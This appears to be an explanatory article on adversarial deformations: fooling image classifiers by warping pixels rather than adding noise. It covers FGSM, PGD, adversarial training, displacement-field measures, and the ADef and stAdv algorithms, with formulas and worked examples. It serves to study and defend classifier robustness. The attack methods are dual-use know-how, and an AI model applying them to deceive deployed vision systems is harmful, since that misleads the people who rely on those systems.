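# Adversarial deformations: fooling image classifiers by moving pixels instead of changing their intensities

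## What are intensity and location perturbations?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that people still see the same thing. There are two broad ways to do this. An *intensity perturbation* adds a small number to each pixel value, which gives the picture faint noise. A *location perturbation* takes pixel values from slightly different places in the picture, so that things move slightly. An *adversarial deformation* is a location perturbation that warps the picture with a field of small displacements, one per pixel, until the classifier gets the label wrong.

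Researchers worked out the basic ideas for intensity perturbations first, and those who study deformations have borrowed nearly all of them.

### Pictures, scores and losses

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Files usually store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so one level is a step of 1/255. Reading out the values in order gives a long list of numbers, $x$.

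Three collections of labelled pictures recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per picture.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet holds photographs of a thousand kinds of thing, which classifiers typically receive at 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

A classifier with $K$ possible labels computes a score for each label from $x$ and returns the label with the highest score. Training it requires a measure of how wrong the scores are, called the *loss*, $L(x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

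The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each quantity increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. This list is the *input gradient*, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, and the attacker uses it to change the pixel values in the direction that increases the loss.

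### Adversarial examples and their size

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified picture $x$ and a wrong label $t$, and looked for the smallest change $d$ that makes the classifier $f$ return $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|d\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+d) = t, \quad x + d \in [0,1]^m$$

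Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution. For every network they studied and every sample picture, they found an altered copy that looked almost the same as the original but that the network misclassified.

These changes can be much smaller than random noise and still cause more errors. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that weren't used to make them, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

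Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, state the two conditions in the definition. The classifier must give $x'$ a different label from $x$, and $x'$ must look similar to $x$. The second condition is hard to define mathematically because nobody has a formula for human perception. As a proxy, researchers count $x'$ as similar whenever $x' - x$ is small in some $\ell_p$ norm. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still states the phenomenon in terms of a very small norm.

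An $\ell_p$ norm measures the size of a list of numbers:

$$\|d\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |d_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_j |d_j|$$

When $p = 2$, the norm $\|d\|_p$ is the ordinary straight-line length of $d$. The $\ell_\infty$ (l-infinity) norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of $d$. An intensity perturbation is a picture $x + d$ with $\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every pixel value may change, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

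The usual $\ell_\infty$ bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The usual bound on MNIST is much larger, at 0.3, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink. People could easily read the digits under their bound of 0.25. For ImageNet, the public leaderboard RobustBench uses 4/255, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*.

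### One step or many

The cheapest way to compute an intensity perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attack raises each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if an increase would raise the loss, and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if a decrease would. It requires only one gradient calculation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

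They explain why such a crude step works by supposing that a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. Adding $d$ to the picture changes the score by $w \cdot d$. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when $d = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ weights of average size $a$, it rises by $\varepsilon a n$, so the effect of a fixed bound grows with the number of pixels. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the bound is 8/255 and the average weight is 0.1, changes of about 0.03 in each value add up to a change of about 9.6 in the score. Real networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough to linear for the same step to work.

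Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves the picture back inside the bound whenever a step takes it outside. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound, $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard attack. They started from a random point inside the bound and used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and 7 or 20 steps of two brightness levels each on CIFAR-10.

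Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions. Runs from 100,000 random starting points around a single picture ended at quite different perturbations but with very similar losses, and none did far better than the rest. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The evidence is experimental and concerns $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

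### Intensity adversarial training

If an attacker can find the worst perturbation within a bound, so can the defender, who can then train on it. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + d, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the $d$ that makes the loss largest for each training picture. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average of those worst-case losses. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of pictures and updates the weights on the altered copies instead of the originals.

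It matters that the training perturbations are worst-case. In an earlier version of the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean pictures and fast-gradient-sign ones, and the error rate on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. A weak attack in the inner step is not enough either. For large perturbation bounds, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step perturbations had no resistance to PGD.

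*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under the strongest perturbation the test finds. Mądry's networks reached 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Progress since then has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the RobustBench entries scores 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks and 93.6% on unaltered pictures. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, where the 98 models on that list average 87.5%, about 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

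### What the attacker can see

The fast gradient sign method and PGD both need the input gradient, so the attacker must have access to the network, including its weights. Researchers call this the *white-box* setting. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be all the scores or just the label. The attacker can then estimate the gradient from many queries, search by trial and error, or compute the perturbation on their own network and hope it also fools the target.

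Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker has less access to the target network. Seven-step PGD cut the accuracy of Mądry's defended CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when it used gradients from an independently trained copy.

The number of parameters in a location perturbation can affect whether an attacker needs gradients to find it. A deformation has thousands of free displacements, and the main algorithms for finding one use gradients. A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues could test a grid of values just by querying the classifier.

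### Moving pixels instead

Mądry and colleagues state the min-max problem for any set of allowed perturbations, so the bound need not be an $\ell_p$ norm. They use the $\ell_\infty$ bound in their study and name broader notions of visual similarity as an important direction for research. Location perturbations are an obvious candidate for this research.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) explains the idea with a distinction from computer graphics. Lighting and material determine how bright a point on an object looks, while geometry determines where that point appears in the picture. Most earlier attacks changed the brightness and kept the geometry fixed. A location perturbation changes the geometry instead, by giving each position in the new picture the value found a short distance away in the original.

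The simplest location perturbation is a translation, which shifts every pixel by the same amount. A rotation about the centre moves pixels more the farther they are from the centre. An adversarial deformation gives each pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, so for a CIFAR-10 picture the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) treat translations as the special case in which the displacement field is constant. Engstrom's rotations and translations fit the same description, except that the attacker may not bend the picture. In all of these, the attacker keeps the movement small, but pixel values can change by any amount.

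The pixel-by-pixel difference between an image and its deformed copy is often very large. If a black pen stroke on white paper moves sideways by its own width, pixels that were 0 become 1 and vice versa. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of the difference is then 1, the maximum possible, although a reader sees the same digit. Engstrom and colleagues point out that closeness in an $\ell_p$ norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary.

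The distinction matters even though any altered picture $x'$ can be written as $x + d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two pictures. An intensity bound large enough to cover small movements would be far too large to be useful. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *NAPPure* about defences that try to remove perturbations, noting that an additive bound wide enough to contain a distortion may also contain plausible pictures of other classes.

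### How the study of location perturbations began

By 2013, image classifiers were commonly trained on slightly deformed images. Szegedy and colleagues remarked that year that this was inefficient because the deformations were random and did not target the network's weaknesses. To find such weaknesses, Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) measured a classifier's invariance as the smallest geometric transformation that changes its label. They found CIFAR-10 networks whose labels changed under combined shifts, rotations and rescalings that a viewer could hardly notice. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with first observing this effect. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard used the same measure in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), and in the same year Engstrom's group showed that small rotations and translations alone can seriously reduce accuracy. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues'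 stAdv and Alaifari and colleagues' ADef extended the approach to free-form deformations. The two groups had come to the problem independently.

The division into intensity and location perturbations comes from Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*. They describe it as rough, and it doesn't cover every kind of perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, lists colour changes and small adversarial patches alongside norm-based and geometric changes. Nan and colleagues divide perturbations into additive and non-additive, and put blur, occlusion and distortion in the second group.

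Xia and Li claim that intensity and location perturbations should matter equally for security, but that few researchers study location perturbations, probably because they are harder to analyse mathematically. They add that defences built for intensity perturbations cannot guarantee protection against location perturbations.

The claim that location perturbations have been neglected has held up fairly well. Bunzel examined 186 RobustBench models in 2026, and all four categories of them use $\ell_p$ bounds. That reflects how the field measures robustness more than the full range of what it has built, but Nan and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that researchers had tested purification defences, which clean a picture before classifying it, mainly on additive noise. Existing defences may still help against location perturbations, because training a classifier against one kind of change might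 also make it more resistant to the other. Only attacks on defended classifiers can show how much.

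## How does a deformation move pixels, and how is its size measured?

A deformation begins with a *displacement field* $t$, which gives every pixel position $u$ a horizontal and a vertical shift. The warped picture $x'$ takes its value at $u$ from a nearby point of the original:

$$x'(u) = x\big(u + t(u)\big)$$

If $t(u)$ points two pixels to the right at every position, each pixel of the new picture shows what was two pixels to its right in the old one, so the content moves two pixels to the left. Xiao and colleagues also define their field as pointing from the new picture back to the old one.

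Near the border, $u + t(u)$ can fall outside the original image. Alaifari and colleagues avoid this by allowing only fields that keep every source point inside it. Other common choices are to treat the outside as black or to repeat the border pixels.

### Why the formula runs backwards

Moving each pixel of the original to its new place would leave holes where the warp stretches the picture, because some positions there would receive no pixel. Enlarging a picture 1.6 times, for example, spreads the same pixels over $1.6^2 = 2.56$ times the area, so they can fill at most about 39% of the new positions.

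Where the warp squeezes the picture, several pixels land on the same position and the picture loses detail. *Animating Pictures with Eulerian Motion Fields* (2020) lists this loss and the holes as the two main defects of the forward method. The software also needs a rule for combining the colliding pixels. There is no definitive rule, which is why, according to *Softmax Splatting for Video Frame Interpolation* (2020), deep learning software supported backward warping but not forward warping.

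The backward formula looks up a value for each position in the new picture, so it fills every position exactly once. To do this, it needs to know where each new pixel came from. *Warping and resampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on computational photography, points out that this requirement can be an obstacle in video work, where often only the forward motion is known. An attacker can avoid the problem because they choose the field themselves and can choose a backward one.

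### Reading a value between pixels

The source point $p = u + t(u)$ usually lies between pixels, where the file stores no value. The standard solution is *bilinear interpolation*, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels:

$$x(p) = \sum_{q \in N(p)} x(q)\,\big(1 - |p_1 - q_1|\big)\big(1 - |p_2 - q_2|\big)$$

Here $N(p)$ is the set of four pixels around $p$, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark horizontal and vertical coordinates. If $p$ lies 0.3 of a pixel to the right of the top-left pixel and 0.2 below it, the top-left pixel gets a weight of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The top-right pixel gets 0.24, the bottom-left 0.14 and the bottom-right 0.06. The weights always add to 1, and in a colour picture the same weights apply to red, green and blue.

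Attackers took this formula from Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, who built a network component that learns to crop, rotate or warp its own input. Such a component can only learn if a small change in the source point produces a small, computable change in the output. Bilinear interpolation meets this condition. Within one square of four pixels, as Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, write it out, the value is $A + Bv + Cw + Dvw$, where $v$ and $w$ are the coordinates of the source point and the other letters are constants that depend on the four pixels. This has a slope in every direction. If $b$ is the distance of $p$ below the top row, the slope towards the right is

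$$\frac{\partial x(p)}{\partial p_1} = (1-b)\,(\text{top right} - \text{top left}) + b\,(\text{bottom right} - \text{bottom left})$$

An attacker can therefore calculate how a tiny displacement of any pixel would change the picture and, in turn, the classifier's loss. Copying the nearest pixel instead would not allow this, because the value would stay constant as the source point moved, then jump when another pixel became the nearest, so the slope would be zero almost everywhere.

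The slope of the bilinear formula changes abruptly when the source point crosses from one square to the next, and at zero displacement every source point lies exactly on a boundary between squares. Jaderberg and colleagues handle this with sub-gradients, which in practice means that the software uses the slope from one side. The slope also depends on only four pixels, so it isn't affected by an edge two pixels away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls these gradients poor and proposes a replacement that samples more points. For attacks that move each pixel by less than one pixel width, the four nearest pixels are usually the ones that matter.

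### A worked example

Take a single row of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1: two black pixels, an edge, and two white ones. Move each source point half a pixel to the right, except the last one, which has no neighbour on that side and stays where it is. Each of the first three new values is then the average of the old value and its right-hand neighbour:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
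| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warped | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the second value changes, by 0.5, which is about sixteen times the usual intensity bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The first and third pixels move just as far, but each has a neighbour of the same brightness, so their values don't change.

The example also shows that a deformation can change intensities as well as move pixels. The original row contained only black and white, but the warped row contains a grey. *Warping and resampling* describes a warp as moving colours without changing them, which is exactly true of a continuous picture but only roughly true of a grid of pixels. Bilinear interpolation also softens the picture slightly. This is usually hard to see, but it can erase a pattern as fine as the pixel grid. Stripes one pixel wide, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, become a uniform 0.5 after a half-pixel shift.

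Warping an already warped picture adds to the softening. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, warn that this produces distorted, blurry results when an attack takes many steps. Their attack instead adds up the displacements and warps the original picture once.

Interpolation averages four pixels of the original picture, so each new value lies between the lowest and highest of the four. The warped picture's values therefore always stay in the valid range. Alaifari and colleagues note that DeepFool, the intensity attack on which they modelled ADef, can push pixel values out of range.

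### From displacement to intensity change

For small displacements, the change at a pixel follows from a first-order expansion of the picture around $u$:

$$x\big(u + t(u)\big) \approx x(u) + \nabla x(u) \cdot t(u)$$

Subtracting $x(u)$ from both sides gives

$$x'(u) - x(u) \approx \nabla x(u) \cdot t(u)$$

The term $\nabla x(u)$ is the *spatial gradient* of the picture, or how fast the brightness changes per pixel as one moves right or down. It depends only on the picture, unlike the input gradient, which also depends on the classifier. The intensity change is roughly the local slope of the brightness times the distance moved in the direction of that slope.

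In the worked example, the brightness rises by 1 per pixel at the edge and the displacement is 0.5, which gives a change of 0.5. The relation is exact there because interpolation is linear between neighbouring pixels. It becomes inaccurate over longer distances. If the second pixel took its value from two pixels to the right, the relation would give a change of 2, but the actual change would be 1. The change also depends on the direction of the displacement. Sliding a long vertical edge up or down changes nothing along most of its length, because the brightness doesn't vary in that direction.

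The same relation connects displacements to the classifier's loss. By the chain rule, the rate at which the loss changes as pixel $u$ is displaced is

$$\nabla_{t(u)} L = \sum_{c} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c(u)}\, \nabla x_c(u)$$

where $c$ runs over the colour channels. This is the *flow gradient*, measured at zero displacement. Each term multiplies the input gradient at a pixel by the picture's own slope there. In a flat area the flow gradient is zero, however sensitive the classifier may be to noise in that area. Alaifari and colleagues derive the same product for the difference between two label scores, and conclude that the fields their algorithm finds will concentrate on the edges in a picture.

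The reported measurements are consistent with the first-order relation. On two MNIST networks, the largest displacement in a successful field averaged 1.20 and 1.08 pixels, and the largest change in pixel value averaged 0.75 and 0.77. On two ImageNet networks, the displacements averaged 0.60 and 0.56 pixels and the changes 0.20 and 0.19. MNIST pictures therefore changed by about 0.6 to 0.7 per pixel of displacement, and ImageNet pictures by about 0.34. The comparison is rough because the largest displacement and the largest change need not occur at the same pixel, but the difference is what one would expect if ink strokes have steeper edges than photographs. Even the ImageNet changes are twelve or thirteen times the 4/255 bound that RobustBench uses.

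### Neither set contains the other

An attacker limited to intensity perturbations can reach any picture in the first of these two sets, and an attacker limited to deformations can reach any picture in the second:

$$\{\,x + d \;:\; \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\} \qquad\qquad \{\,x' \;:\; x'(u) = x(u + t(u)),\ \|t(u)\|_2 \le \delta \text{ for all } u\,\}$$

The number $\delta$ is the *displacement budget*, the largest distance that any pixel may move. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar pair of sets, with bounded rotations and shifts instead of free-form warps.

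By the first-order relation, a warp leaves the first set if the slope times the displacement exceeds $\varepsilon$ at any pixel. At a sharp edge between black and white, a displacement of 0.04 of a pixel changes the intensity by more than 8/255. The much looser MNIST bound of 0.3 allows a displacement of only 0.3 of a pixel there.

Alaifari and colleagues illustrate this with one MNIST digit and three altered copies. They shift the first copy by two pixels along one axis and one along the other, rotate the second by 10 degrees, and bend the third with an arbitrary smooth field. All three deformations look minor, but the copies are far from the original in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The shift moves every pixel by about 2.2 pixels, while the rotation moves the corners by about 3.3 and hardly moves the middle.

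Intensity perturbations can make some changes that no deformation can. If all the pixels within reach of $u$ have the same value, their weighted average is that value, whatever the field. A deformation therefore cannot change a blank sky, while the fast gradient sign method can cover it with noise of 8/255. A deformation also cannot make the brightest pixel of a picture any brighter. Because all three colour channels move together, a grey picture stays grey under a deformation, whereas an intensity perturbation can tint it.

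An $\ell_\infty$ bound lets every pixel's value change by up to the same amount, whereas under a deformation the possible change depends on the contrast nearby. In a small example from Ruoss and colleagues, pixels may move by up to half a pixel along each axis. A pixel with the value 0 can then take any value between 0 and 0.25, and a neighbouring pixel with the value 0.5 can take any value between 0.25 and 0.75.

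Small deformations of soft, low-contrast images are also ordinary intensity perturbations. If the brightness never changes by more than 0.05 per pixel, a deformation that moves pixels by at most 0.3 of a pixel changes no value by more than about 0.015, well inside the 8/255 bound.

### Measuring the field instead of the picture

Since the pixel-by-pixel difference is a poor guide to how a warped picture looks, researchers measure the displacement field itself. Alaifari and colleagues take the length of the longest displacement:

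$$\|t\|_T = \max_u \|t(u)\|_2$$

They call this measure a proxy for the visual difference, which they say is not straightforward to capture. Their algorithm looks for a small deformation field but sets no fixed limit on its size. They count the result as a success if no pixel has moved by more than three pixels. Three pixels is 1% of the width of a 299-pixel-wide photograph but nearly 11% of the width of an MNIST image.

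Xiao and colleagues measure how unevenly the pixels move. If $t(p)$ and $t(q)$ are the displacements of a pixel and one of its neighbours, their roughness penalty is

$$L_{\text{flow}}(t) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \|t(p) - t(q)\|_2$$

where $N(p)$ now stands for the pixels next to $p$. The attack adds this penalty, multiplied by a small weight, to the quantity it minimises. Neighbouring pixels then tend to move together, which keeps outlines intact. But a shift of the whole picture has no roughness at all, so the penalty by itself puts no limit on how far a picture may shift.

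Zhang and Wang object that a penalty of this kind doesn't quantify an attack's strength. Two classifiers can be compared fairly only if the attacks on both are subject to the same limit, such as $\varepsilon$ for intensity perturbations. They therefore fix a limit on the longest displacement in advance, requiring $\|t(u)\|_2 \le \delta$ for every pixel. By trial and inspection, they chose a $\delta$ of about 1% of the image width, or about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, as a reasonable balance between image quality and attack success.

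Budgets from different papers are easy to misread because the units vary. Jaderberg and colleagues use coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the picture, so a budget of 0.01 is 0.16 of a pixel on CIFAR-10. If 0.01 is instead a share of the image width, it is 0.32 of a pixel. Xia and Li give the budget in their experiments as 0.01, without a unit.

*DeformRS* (2021) measures the field by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all the squared displacements. This length grows with the number of pixels that move. Shifting a whole $28 \times 28$ MNIST image by two pixels gives a length of $2 \times 28 = 56$, while moving a single pixel by the same distance gives 2. A limit small enough to be useful for free-form warps therefore rules out shifts that a viewer would barely notice, a trade-off that *DeformRS* acknowledges.

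These measures can rank the same fields in opposite orders. The values below are for three simple fields on a 32 by 32 picture and ignore the borders. The penalty counts each pair of neighbours twice, as in the formula.

| Field | Longest displacement (pixels) | Roughness penalty | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture shifted by 1 pixel | 1.00 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Rotation by 2 degrees about the centre | 0.77 | 139 | 14.6 |
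| Pixels shifted 0.3 left or right in a chequerboard pattern | 0.30 | 2,381 | 9.6 |

The chequerboard field has the shortest longest displacement of the three, but it is the one that makes straight edges ragged. The shift is the largest by this measure and leaves every shape intact. Ruoss and colleagues show the same effect on an MNIST digit, which looks visibly pixelated under a small but rough field and more natural under a larger, smooth one. Zhang and Wang also found that their images differed more from the originals as the budget approached one pixel, which they attributed to having no penalty on roughness.

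Ruoss and colleagues therefore limit both quantities. No pixel may move by more than $\delta$, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most $\gamma$ along either axis. Setting $\gamma = 0$ allows only shifts of the whole picture. The smallest non-zero value in their experiments, 0.001, adds very little bending. Opposite corners of an MNIST picture are 54 single-pixel steps apart, so their displacements can differ by at most 0.054 of a pixel along each axis. Results at that setting are therefore mostly about shifts.

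Smoother deformations need larger displacements to fool a classifier. When Alaifari and colleagues smoothed their fields for an ImageNet network with wider and wider filters, the average longest displacement rose from 0.53 pixels with no smoothing to 1.17 with the widest filter. The share of attacks that succeeded within the three-pixel limit fell from 99% to 68%. Some of those failures may be due more to the limit than to the attack, because a smooth field can exceed three pixels on a large photograph and still be hard to see. Alaifari and colleagues call the limit rather conservative in such cases.

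Alaifari and colleagues point out another weakness. Two fields of different sizes can produce exactly the same picture, so the size of a field is not a true distance between two pictures. This can happen in flat areas such as the blank margin of an MNIST digit, where moving source points by three pixels within the margin changes nothing in the picture but raises the longest displacement to three. A measured size therefore shows only that a field of that size is enough to produce the warped picture, and a smaller one might also be enough.

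The budget also determines which everyday movements count as deformations. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.3 pixels limits rotation to less than 0.8 degrees, because larger rotations move the corners too far. On a 224-pixel photograph, a rotation of one degree moves the corners by about 2.8 pixels, more than 1% of the width. At the CIFAR-10 budget, no source point moves even halfway to the next pixel, so attacks at this scale work entirely by blending each pixel with its neighbours. If the software copied the nearest pixel instead of interpolating, every warp within the budget would return the original picture unchanged.

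## How are adversarial deformations computed?

To deform a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, an attacker has to choose 178,802 numbers, two for each pixel. There are too many combinations to try them all, so most algorithms start from the flow gradient, which measures how a tiny displacement of each pixel would affect the classifier. The algorithms differ in the kind of displacement field they aim for. ADef (2018) solves for a small field that changes the label. stAdv (2018) balances misclassification against roughness and sets no limit on the size of the field. Zhang and Wang's generalised gradient sign method (2019) raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed displacement budget.

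### ADef: solving for a small field

Suppose a classifier correctly gives a picture $x$ the label $l$, and the attacker wants it to return $k$ instead. Let $F_l$ and $F_k$ be the classifier's scores for the two labels. ADef uses the *score gap* $f(x) = F_k(x) - F_l(x)$, which is negative at first. Once it becomes positive, $k$ scores higher than $l$.

Let $\alpha(u)$ be the flow gradient at pixel $u$ with the score gap in place of the loss: the gap's sensitivity to the pixel's value times the slope of the brightness there, summed over the colour channels. A tiny displacement $t(u)$ changes the gap by about $\alpha(u) \cdot t(u)$, and adding up the effects of all the pixels gives a linear approximation of the gap after the warp:

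$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \sum_u \alpha(u) \cdot t(u)$$

The attacker wants the right-hand side to reach zero. That is one equation with two unknowns per pixel, so infinitely many fields satisfy it. Alaifari and colleagues take the least-squares solution, which has the smallest sum of squared displacements:

$$t(u) = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_v \|\alpha(v)\|_2^2}\; \alpha(u)$$

Each pixel moves in the direction that closes the gap fastest, and pixels with more influence on the gap move farther. Alberti (2019), in *Adversarial deformations for DNNs*, a talk by one of ADef's designers, presents this alongside the formula for DeepFool, the intensity attack behind it:

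$$d = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\; \nabla f(x)$$

The two formulas have the same form, but ADef replaces the input gradient of the gap with $\alpha$, so it produces displacements instead of changes in brightness.

The approximation holds only for small displacements, and one step is usually not enough. ADef therefore warps the picture, computes a new field from the warped copy, and repeats this until the label changes. In the main experiments this took between four and seven steps on average. Sometimes the steps converge on a point where the two scores are tied. To overshoot that point, ADef adds up the fields from all the steps, enlarges the total by 20% on MNIST or 10% on ImageNet, and applies it to the original picture.

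Adding the fields is itself an approximation. If $t_1$ is the first field and $t_2$ the second, warping twice gives

$$x''(u) = x\big(u + t_2(u) + t_1(u + t_2(u))\big)$$

while the sum uses $t_1(u)$ in place of $t_1(u + t_2(u))$. The difference is small if the first field hardly varies over the distance of the second displacement. Alaifari's group consider the sum a good approximation when the number of steps is moderate, and they use it to check whether a result stays within their limit of three pixels.

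The attacker can also let ADef select the wrong label. ADef then computes a field for each candidate label and keeps the field whose longest displacement is smallest. On MNIST, all nine wrong labels are candidates, so each step needs the gradients of ten scores. On ImageNet, where the same search would need a thousand gradients, ADef considers only the label with the second-highest probability.

### One step by hand

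In this example, the pixels in a row of five can move only left or right, and the score gap is −0.22. In the table, "sensitivity" is how much the gap rises per unit of brightness added at a pixel, and a positive displacement points right.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope to the right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
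| Product, $\alpha$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacement | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| New value | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |

The squares of the products add up to 0.44. Since 0.22 / 0.44 = 0.5, each displacement is half the product above it. The second pixel's source point moves farthest, by 0.3 of a pixel, which raises the pixel's value from 0.2 to 0.38.

If the sensitivities stay constant, the new values raise the gap by 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.26, to +0.04, and the classifier chooses the wrong label. The formula was meant to bring the gap to exactly zero. It overshot because the third source point moved left, where the brightness changes by 0.6 per pixel, while the calculation used the slope of 0.2 on its right. In a real network the sensitivities change too, so a step can also fall short.

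DeepFool would instead change each value in the same row in proportion to its sensitivity, so most of the change would go to the last two pixels. Their values would rise to about 1.03, above the valid maximum. ADef doesn't change those pixels, because the brightness to their right doesn't vary.

### Why displacements gather at edges

In ADef's formula, the displacement at a pixel is proportional to the slope of the brightness there. Suppose the classifier is equally sensitive to two pixels, one on an edge where the brightness changes by 0.5 per pixel and the other in gentle shading where it changes by 0.01. The edge pixel moves 50 times as far, and each unit of its movement has 50 times the effect, so it contributes 2,500 times as much to closing the gap.

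Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the fields that stAdv produces, although stAdv computes them differently. The displacements were usually larger near edges, and sometimes pointed in different directions along the same edge. In a photograph of a mountain bike that also contained other objects, nearly 90% of the displacements were on the bike. This was true whether the target label was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat, but the directions differed between labels.

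To keep edges from becoming ragged, ADef applies a Gaussian filter, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it. If $S$ stands for the filter, the smoothed field is

$$t(u) = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_v \|(S\alpha)(v)\|_2^2}\; (SS\alpha)(u)$$

The filter $S$ is applied twice so that the smoothed field solves the same equation as the original one. Because $S$ is symmetric, $\sum_u \alpha(u) \cdot (SS\alpha)(u)$ equals $\sum_u \|(S\alpha)(u)\|_2^2$, which cancels the denominator.

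Smoothness comes at a cost, since the unsmoothed solution has the smallest sum of squared displacements and any other solution must have a larger one. Where neighbouring vectors point in opposite directions, averaging cancels them, and the rest of the field has to grow to compensate. Alaifari and colleagues measured the effect on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by varying the filter's standard deviation:

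| Filter width (pixels) | Success within 3 pixels | Average longest displacement (pixels) | Average largest change in pixel value | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.31 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.37 | 5.5 |

A narrow filter, with a width of 1, lowers the success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points and reduces the number of steps in the search. The averages for the wider filters are too favourable because they include only successful attacks. A field that needs a displacement of four pixels counts as a failure and is left out. Nearly a third of the attacks fail at a width of 8, so the typical displacement needed for a field that smooth must be larger than the average of 1.17 pixels.

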